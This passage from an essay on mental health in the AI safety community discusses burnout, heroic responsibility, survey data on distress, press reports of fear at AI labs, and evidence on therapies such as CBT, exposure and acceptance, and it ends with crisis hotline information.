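| Deadline at 12 months, last 3 months count triple | 13.8 | 18.0 |

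The length of recovery matters as much as the deadline. A sprinter who returns to normal within 3.6 months stays ahead for good, while a full year of burnout leaves them 4.2 units behind. Someone who alternates six months of sprinting with six of burnout averages 0.9 units a month, which is worse than never sprinting. People who have never burned out can't know their own recovery time, and if they underestimate it, they can lose more work to burnout than they gain by sprinting.

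The last two rows depend on when work matters most. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a LessWrong post, notes that people sometimes say most of the relevant safety work will happen at "crunch time" and that present work is marginal. The writer suspects they are short of ideas, but sees some logic in the claim because AI systems may do more and more of the alignment research. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who works on risk assessment at the research organisation METR, discusses crunch time as a potentially short window in The Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026).

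If that is right, someone who sprints too early may be exhausted when their work is worth most. One LessWrong commenter argues that most people should relax more now and sprint as the end gets near, while a few keep sprinting in case it comes early. In the example, a person who works steadily for six months and then sprints for six produces 21.6 units when the last three months count triple, easily the best result. But this only works for people who can recognise the last six months when they arrive. Early work may also be worth more than it looks if other people build on it.

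### Taking charge and taking the blame

Someone who accepted this arithmetic might still be unable to stop, because under Harry's rule exhaustion is just another excuse. In the comments on the compilation, Jessica Taylor (jessicata) wrote that she had taken heroic responsibility literally. She reasoned that if everything that happens was her fault, she was responsible for more evil than any dictator, and she came to think that she must have evil intentions and be partly demonic. She also feared that her blog posts criticising the community might lead to the world being destroyed. She pointed out that therapists tell people nearly the opposite, for example that abuse they suffered wasn't their fault and that they shouldn't depend on controlling others.

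A defender replied that causing a problem is different from taking responsibility for it. When heavy rain threatened his organisation's property in Berkeley, someone took responsibility for preventing water damage, though they hadn't caused the rain. A colleague volunteered to save a wiki on computational complexity that was about to go offline. On the defender's teams, taking responsibility means that one person is really trying to achieve the goal and everyone else knows whom to ask about it. He thinks someone can take responsibility for preventing extinction in the same way, and that failing wouldn't make them wicked.

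Another commenter explained how people move from one meaning to the other. Someone who treats every event as something they should be trying to improve, and who refuses to accept that there was nothing they could have done, will conclude that every disaster happened partly because they didn't prevent it, which can easily lead to blame.

The defender's distinction is sound and answers Taylor's conclusion. But Harry says in the passage that whatever happens "it's always your fault," so Taylor had read it correctly and the defender was proposing a better rule. Taylor's experience is only one case, and she accepts that her personality probably contributed, that she overestimated her control over other people, and that she doesn't know how typical her reaction is. Still, the examples that make heroic responsibility look healthy are all small tasks. A volunteer can tell whether a wiki is online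 and can hand it to someone else, whereas nobody can ever finish preventing extinction. The quotation readers objected to is no longer in Scammell and DivineMango's advice section, which now has a gentler passage about attempting the impossible in its place.

### Valentine's two challenges

Valentine thinks that for many people the feeling of emergency isn't really about AI. In "Here's the exit", which Scammell and DivineMango include as a controversial option, he accepts that the risk is real but describes much of the discussion on LessWrong as an addictive game that runs on the body's fight-or-flight response. He argues that people think intensely about doom to avoid feeling an older pain, and that anyone panicking over a danger that doesn't require action within minutes is "living in a mental hallucination." His remedy is to "land on earth and get sober", which means pausing when the thoughts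 come, noticing one's body and breath, and gradually facing the fear underneath. He thinks people can't help much with AI until they have done this.

Some readers recognised themselves in Valentine's piece, and one wished they had read it during a bad spiral in 2018. Others said it described nothing in their experience, or that its commanding tone made them feel worse. One critic would have accepted the claim that some people's terror has other causes, but objected that Valentine wrote as though everyone's did. Another noted that people have always done important work while still dealing with their fears.

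The rule about minutes is also too strict. A commenter imagined being locked in a room without water, where trying every combination on a five-digit lock could take 28 hours. The person is in real danger and needs to act urgently, but won't die in the next few minutes. A reply pointed out that panic would still make the person worse at trying combinations, and this more modest point is worth keeping.

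In June 2025 Valentine made a milder proposal, which several readers thought more reasonable. He asked the community to consider chilling out in 2028 if the situation still felt basically the same. If doom still seemed just around the corner after two decades of frightening people into action, he thought, the community would have reason to look at the emotional causes of its alarm and to work towards a future people want. He suggested that some of the alarm might come from trauma in infancy.

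The date drew the most informed objections. One commenter said that most people with fairly short timelines expected the decisive period between 2032 and 2037, so they would learn little from an uneventful 2028. Valentine replied that he hadn't known this. Another commenter suggested 2032 or 2034, because growth in computing power would probably slow around 2030. Others objected to the theory about trauma because explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false. One commenter proposed instead using a standard mood questionnaire to measure whether people feel worse after they become convinced of the risk.

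With thirteen months to go, Valentine's condition already looks unlikely to hold. One common measure of AI progress is the length of software task, in human working time, that the best models can complete half the time. It doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, and an estimate from early 2026 put it at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. That figure is rough because the tests include few tasks that long, but the trend is clearly upward. The predicted catastrophe hasn't happened, but AI has clearly advanced since June 2025. One would therefore expect alarm to rise whether or not Valentine is right about trauma, so his test can't show whether he is. One commenter asked why anyone should wait until 2028 to calm down. Nobody needs to, because people can drop habits that make them miserable and ineffective even while AI is advancing quickly.

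### Requests to writers

Other readers want changes in how people write about the danger. On the EA Forum, tcelferact said posts with titles like "We're All Gonna Die" were very hard to read and made them use the forum less. tcelferact suggested that writers ask themselves what they want readers to do, and have a good answer. Yudkowsky's letter to Time magazine was harrowing but passed this test, because it called for support for particular political measures.

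A commenter replied that the truth should come before the emotional climate. tcelferact had already said that nobody should censor a realistic appraisal, so the two disagree less than they seem to. A new forecast may be worth publishing even if nobody knows what to do about it, but that doesn't justify a post that only repeats familiar despair. The request could also backfire for readers who already can't stop working, because every alarming post would give them another job. Writers can reduce that pressure by saying who is in a position to act.

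A climate researcher wanted outside experts, including critics of short timelines, to vouch for alarming scenarios such as *AI 2027* before their release, partly because such scenarios can harm people's mental health. A co-author of *AI 2027* replied that about a hundred people had commented on drafts, and that approval from sceptics might frighten readers more by making the story harder to dismiss. The co-author was more interested in the researcher's other suggestion of publishing critics' comments alongside the scenario. Frightened readers would then see the strongest objections together with the story.

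## How common the distress is and what helps

In 2026 Spencer Greenberg's team surveyed people who work on existential risk, animal welfare and building the effective altruism community. The team wanted to find out how many people are struggling, which personal accounts can't show. Greenberg and Rodriguez discussed the results in their 80,000 Hours podcast episode.

### The 2026 survey

Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some people dropped out. Rodriguez puts the overall sample at about 80. Respondents were typically aged 25 to 45 and had worked in their field for less than ten years. They chose the problems they faced from a list, and the median respondent chose six.

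| Problem | Share of respondents |
|---|---:|
| Being unable to switch off after work | 68% |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Feelings of guilt | 56% |
| Worry or anxiety about the work | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Relationship difficulties connected to the work | 28% |
| Fear of death, their own or other people's | 22% |

Just over half (52%) said these problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Yet very few showed signs of generalised anxiety disorder or major depression, a combination that surprised Rodriguez. Greenberg's explanation is that people can struggle badly without meeting the criteria for either disorder. The two questionnaires would also miss other conditions, and perhaps people whose medication is working.

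Even with a random sample of 80 people, each percentage could easily be ten points off, so imposter syndrome's one-point lead over burnout isn't meaningful. The sample wasn't random, which could bias the figures in either direction. They may be too high if people who were struggling were keener to respond, or too low if those who struggled most had already left the field. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The published figures also combine all cause areas, so they don't give a rate for AI safety.

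An EA Forum writer who found the results worrying asked Claude Fable 5, an AI model, to estimate how much work the AI safety field loses to poor mental health. It put the loss at 6–7% of total output, with a range of roughly 3% to 13%. The writer only skimmed the calculation but suspected that the true loss, which nobody has measured, was larger.

### Fear of catastrophe or a stressful job

One commenter on the forum doubted that fear of extinction explained most of this. Long hours, competition for status and uncertain careers make people unhappy in many fields, and the commenter thought blaming the exceptional importance of one's work instead was flattering. With an AI model's help, the commenter gathered similar figures on early-career academics. In one Australian study, 42% of PhD students had frequent imposter thoughts, and in a *Nature* survey, 51% of postdocs had considered leaving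 because of work-related mental health concerns.

Most of these comparisons are loose. The 68% who can't switch off were compared with the 78% of PhD students who ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns, which is a different complaint. The 32% who reported any degree of loneliness were compared with the 24% of doctoral researchers in Berlin who were severely or very severely lonely during the pandemic.

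Clinical symptoms allow a somewhat fairer comparison. A meta-analysis of 15,626 PhD students found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% and of anxiety in 17%. Greenberg gave no percentage for his respondents, but his "very few" suggests lower rates. This would mean that people who work on the world's worst problems have clinical symptoms less often than PhD students, though a survey of about 80 volunteers can't establish that. But the survey doesn't show that AI safety work is unusually harmful.

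Another commenter objected that academia has low pay, too many PhDs and no job security, whereas AI safety is comparatively well funded, so if distress is similar in both, the subject of AI safety must be adding to it. Bene, also on the EA Forum, replied that much of the field is just as insecure. Training programme organisers expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, many of them short or part-time, in a field that had perhaps 1,100 full-time staff the year before. Of 647 people who had completed such fellowships, about a fifth had done more than one. MATS, a research training programme, followed one group of 18 for five months after their extended fellowships and found about three of them unemployed. Bene concludes that similar rates of distress are poor evidence that fear of catastrophe adds to it, but doesn't claim that the fear is unimportant.

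Even matching rates wouldn't settle the argument, because different causes can produce the same amount of distress. A better test would compare people within the field, such as permanent staff and short-term fellows who have the same p(doom). Greenberg's data might also help, since people in animal welfare face unlimited, urgent work too but don't expect to die if it fails. If they report the same problems at the same rates as people in AI safety, fear of extinction is probably not the main cause.

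The ranking of problems, with work habits at the top and fear of death at the bottom, slightly favours the ordinary explanation that working conditions cause the distress. But someone may be unable to stop working because they think everyone could die. Both causes probably contribute, and the balance matters for employers because therapy can't fix problems such as three-month contracts.

### Press reports from AI institutions

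In September 2026, the Financial Times reported on strain among people who test and build advanced AI. The Korean journalist 이 (2026), in *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가* ("Are we making a monster?"), relayed its account of the AI Security Institute, a British government body that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced models. Several employees had taken leave for psychological difficulties or sought professional counselling. Four people familiar with the situation blamed intense testing before each new release and the speed at which AI was spreading and improving. People on the EA Forum had argued over these same two explanations. We can't tell how unusual this is without knowing how many employees took leave and how many usually do.

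*When Testing AI Tests Us*, by Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, considers the mental health of "red teams", people who look for harmful behaviour in AI models by acting as malicious users. Spending the day in that role could upset even someone who doesn't fear extinction.

Coverage of AI companies has mostly been about fear rather than illness. In January, Fortune (2026) described anxiety about losing skills and work to AI. It quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who saw his coding ability as part of his identity and was shaken to see AI overtake him. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) quoted the OpenAI employee Hieu Pham: "I finally feel the existential threat that AI is posing."

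On 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public interest, which grew when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Coxon then told the BBC that his former colleagues were frightened too (The News International, *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says*, 2026). Axios reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked and concerned" (*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

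These articles show that the fear has spread beyond internet forums to people who see unreleased models. They can't show how common it is, because reporters hear mostly from people who want to talk. A frightened employee may also still be sleeping and working well.

### Therapy when the fear may be justified

Greenberg's team also asked what had helped most. Therapy, medication and talking to friends or family stood out among the people who had tried each one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some would have recovered anyway. Trials on ordinary anxiety and depression give better evidence about the methods, though the trials discussed here did not specifically recruit people who feared AI.

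In cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), people try to change the thoughts and habits that keep a problem going. In one common exercise, they list the evidence for and against a fear, such as the fear that a friend who hasn't answered a text dislikes them. They often find that the fear was exaggerated and feel better. Greenberg thinks this is the wrong approach for somebody who has already studied AI risk for months, since they will go through the evidence again and reach the same frightening answer.

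In *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov describes a disguised case, Bella, whose therapist treats her fear of AI as irrational. She becomes more anxious because even her therapist doesn't understand her. A therapist can avoid this mistake without sharing a client's p(doom). They can set the forecast aside and work on the insomnia, or on the belief that every evening off is a moral failure.

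Weighing the evidence can still help people with imposter syndrome, who may have ignored years of their own good work, and people who feel certain of doom. Greenberg says anyone who is certain of doom is overconfident. Rodriguez finds it helpful to think about the possible worlds in which the problem is real but solvable, because her work can make a difference only in those. She lets herself feel sad about the others.

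**Exposure.** People usually become less afraid of something by facing it and finding that the disaster they expected doesn't happen. Greenberg had severe social anxiety in his early twenties, and his therapist told him to talk to five strangers in a bar. He began by asking people the time and eventually asked men he didn't know for a hug. He expected someone to punch him, but nobody reacted badly.

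Exposure is a standard treatment for anxiety, but it can't work in quite the usual way for fear of extinction, because nobody can go through the feared event and learn that it was harmless. A person can still practise the things that fear has made them avoid, such as planning a holiday for next year or reading one forecast without spending the night looking for others. Rodriguez warns that people often start with too large a step, which only confirms their sense that the thing is unbearable. Starting with the most frightening version, called flooding, can work, but Greenberg doesn't recommend it because people tend to run away or rely on coping rituals. AISafety.info suggests that readers picture their families dying, which is close to flooding without a therapist present.

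**Acceptance.** Greenberg, like Ruby, thinks people can accept a danger and still fight it. He adds that acceptance helps partly by changing what they compare their lives with. For example, someone who had $10,000 and lost $3,000 feels terrible about the remaining $7,000, while someone who had $4,000 and gained $3,000 is delighted with the same balance.

Trials support acceptance and commitment therapy, which is built around this idea. A-Tjak and colleagues (2015) pooled 39 randomised trials of the therapy for various mental and physical health problems. It did better than waiting lists and usual care, and about as well as established treatments such as CBT. That makes it a reasonable choice for a fear that argument can't remove, although researchers should test it on people who fear AI catastrophe.

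### Why checking the news keeps people anxious

Another of Ivanov's cases, Chang, studies the inner workings of AI models at a lab. He constantly checks AI safety influencers on Twitter, reads LessWrong and watches podcasts about AI.

Greenberg explains why it may not with the example of a friend who flies regularly but is still terrified of flying. The friend checks the weather reports obsessively and cancels if conditions look doubtful. From every safe landing he learns that flying is safe as long as he checks the weather, so he has to keep checking. A person who follows every AI announcement may likewise learn that they can cope only while they are watching.

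Rodriguez pointed out that flying is safe, whereas AI may not be. But the checking doesn't make anyone safer from AI. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, a worried reader finds only a reminder of a danger they already knew about. If each reminder is still a shock, more reminders probably won't help.

He subscribes to a service that sends him one news story a day. For people who need to follow AI for work, he suggests choosing a few trusted sources, so that they don't feel they must keep checking for news they missed. He also advises replacing scrolling with something that meets the same need. A tired person who gives up social media to do more work loses the little rest it gave them, so a walk or a call with a friend would be a better replacement.

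The explanation fits what clinicians know about how reassurance and checking maintain anxiety. The specific limits are Greenberg's own advice, and he cites no trial of them among people worried about AI. The limits take little effort and are easy to reverse, so a reader can try them for two weeks and see whether they sleep better.

### Peer groups, friends and coaches

Rethink Wellbeing runs groups in which peers guide one another through a structured therapy programme. Its operations lead said on the EA Forum that participants in earlier groups appeared to gain 4 to 8 productive hours a week. That would be 10–20% of a 40-hour week, a large gain for a free programme.

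The figure comes from the provider, and those groups recruited ambitious altruists in general, not just AI safety workers. The figure doesn't necessarily conflict with the estimate that the whole field loses 6–7% of its output, because people who sign up may be losing much more than average. But they may also sign up during a bad month and improve without help. Rethink Wellbeing could test this by randomly giving places to half of a group of applicants and comparing them with the others, who would join later. Until somebody does that, the support is a better reason to join than the extra hours, which are uncertain.

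Groups can help even when they aren't about feelings. A commenter who had worked in another safety-critical industry described regular meetings where people from different organisations compared technical problems. Nobody intended the meetings as emotional support, but the commenter stopped feeling alone with the problem. Another commenter proposed paying for places in local sports leagues.

A community can also make things worse. One newcomer who commented on *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* found AI safety much less supportive than other technical fields, and thought the constant criticism could be demotivating. Greenberg has been to social events in the San Francisco Bay Area where he couldn't have a single conversation that wasn't about AI. Survey respondents advised newcomers to keep friends outside the field, which seems wise even for people who love their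 colleagues.

Friends outside the field may think the fear is absurd. Greenberg recommends telling them what the work feels like instead of trying to win the argument. A brother who thinks AI is overhyped can still sympathise with someone who finds their job disturbing and hasn't slept. Rodriguez doubted that all her friends and family could do this, and some people will need to find sympathy elsewhere.

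Coaching may suit someone who is basically well but can't keep boundaries around work or decide what to do next. The evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for therapy. It comes mainly from clients' and coaches' experience, and no trial has tested coaching in this group. A coach can't replace a clinician when someone is ill.

### Action, including for people with little influence

Some respondents said their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. A couple complained that the survey had no option to say the work had improved their mental health. One of them had been struggling with hopelessness and said it largely went away.

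Behavioural activation, a treatment for depression, offers a plausible explanation. Depressed people stop doing things they value, which gives them less reason to get up. The therapist asks them to plan activities, predict how much they will enjoy each one, and then compare the prediction with how much they did. They usually enjoy the activities more than they expected. Richards and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 440 adults with depression in England to this treatment or to CBT, and found that it worked about as well even though the staff who delivered it had less training.

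The treatment doesn't have to involve reducing the risk from AI, so these trials don't show that AI safety work is therapeutic. Cooking for friends or joining a choir would be enough, which means people with no realistic way into the field can use it too. People made miserable by AI safety work may have left before Greenberg's team could ask them, and 45% of those who stayed had thought about doing less or leaving. Another project would probably be bad for someone who already can't relax.

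Research on climate anxiety suggests that acting with other people may help. For *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (2022), Schwartz, Benoit and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 American students. Those with more climate anxiety tended to have more symptoms of depression, but the link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning. It was no weaker among students who changed their own habits. The students chose whether to campaign, so perhaps those who were coping better had more energy for it. If campaigning did help, being with other people may have mattered as much as any effect on the climate.

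Someone with little influence might therefore join a local group, if there is one, and leave the strategy to the group. An EA Forum commenter advised people who don't work on AI and live far from others who share their worry to contact their elected representatives every month or two, delete Twitter, and otherwise not think about it too much. This limits what they have to do, which is useful for someone who feels guilty however much they do. It won't satisfy anyone who needs to see results, since one letter will rarely produce any.

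### Getting help

Some practitioners seem to have time to spare. The EA Mental Health Navigator listed about 80 providers in 2026, yet one coach who had served the community for nearly five years had received perhaps a dozen enquiries outside conferences. The EA Forum writer who publicised the survey had not found the existing directories very helpful when looking for a therapist. People can't tell from a long list who is good, who has space, or who will take a fear of AI seriously.

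Rethink Wellbeing has trouble reaching people too. It advertises mainly on forums, in Slack channels and through organisations it already knows, so it misses people who have no contact with any of these. People far from London or the Bay Area are especially likely to be left out. The commenter who recommended deleting Twitter said they had found so little understanding outside such hubs that thinking about AI safety at all was "crazymaking".

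Online groups and appointments help people who live far from support. Someone who can only find a local therapist with no knowledge of AI can explain at the first session that they have already examined the evidence and want help with sleep, panic or guilt. If the therapist keeps debating the forecast, it is reasonable to look for another. Employers can help by paying for treatment and giving people time for it. Survey respondents urged newcomers to act at the first signs of distress, such as waking up stressed every day, rather than wait for burnout.

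Someone who has suicidal thoughts, or who can't eat, sleep or get through an ordinary day, needs a clinician or a crisis service rather than an online forum, a coach or a peer group. In the United States, people can call or text 988 at any hour. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, they can call Samaritans on 116 123. Anyone in immediate danger should call the emergency services. People don't have to justify their fear of AI to get help from any of these services.
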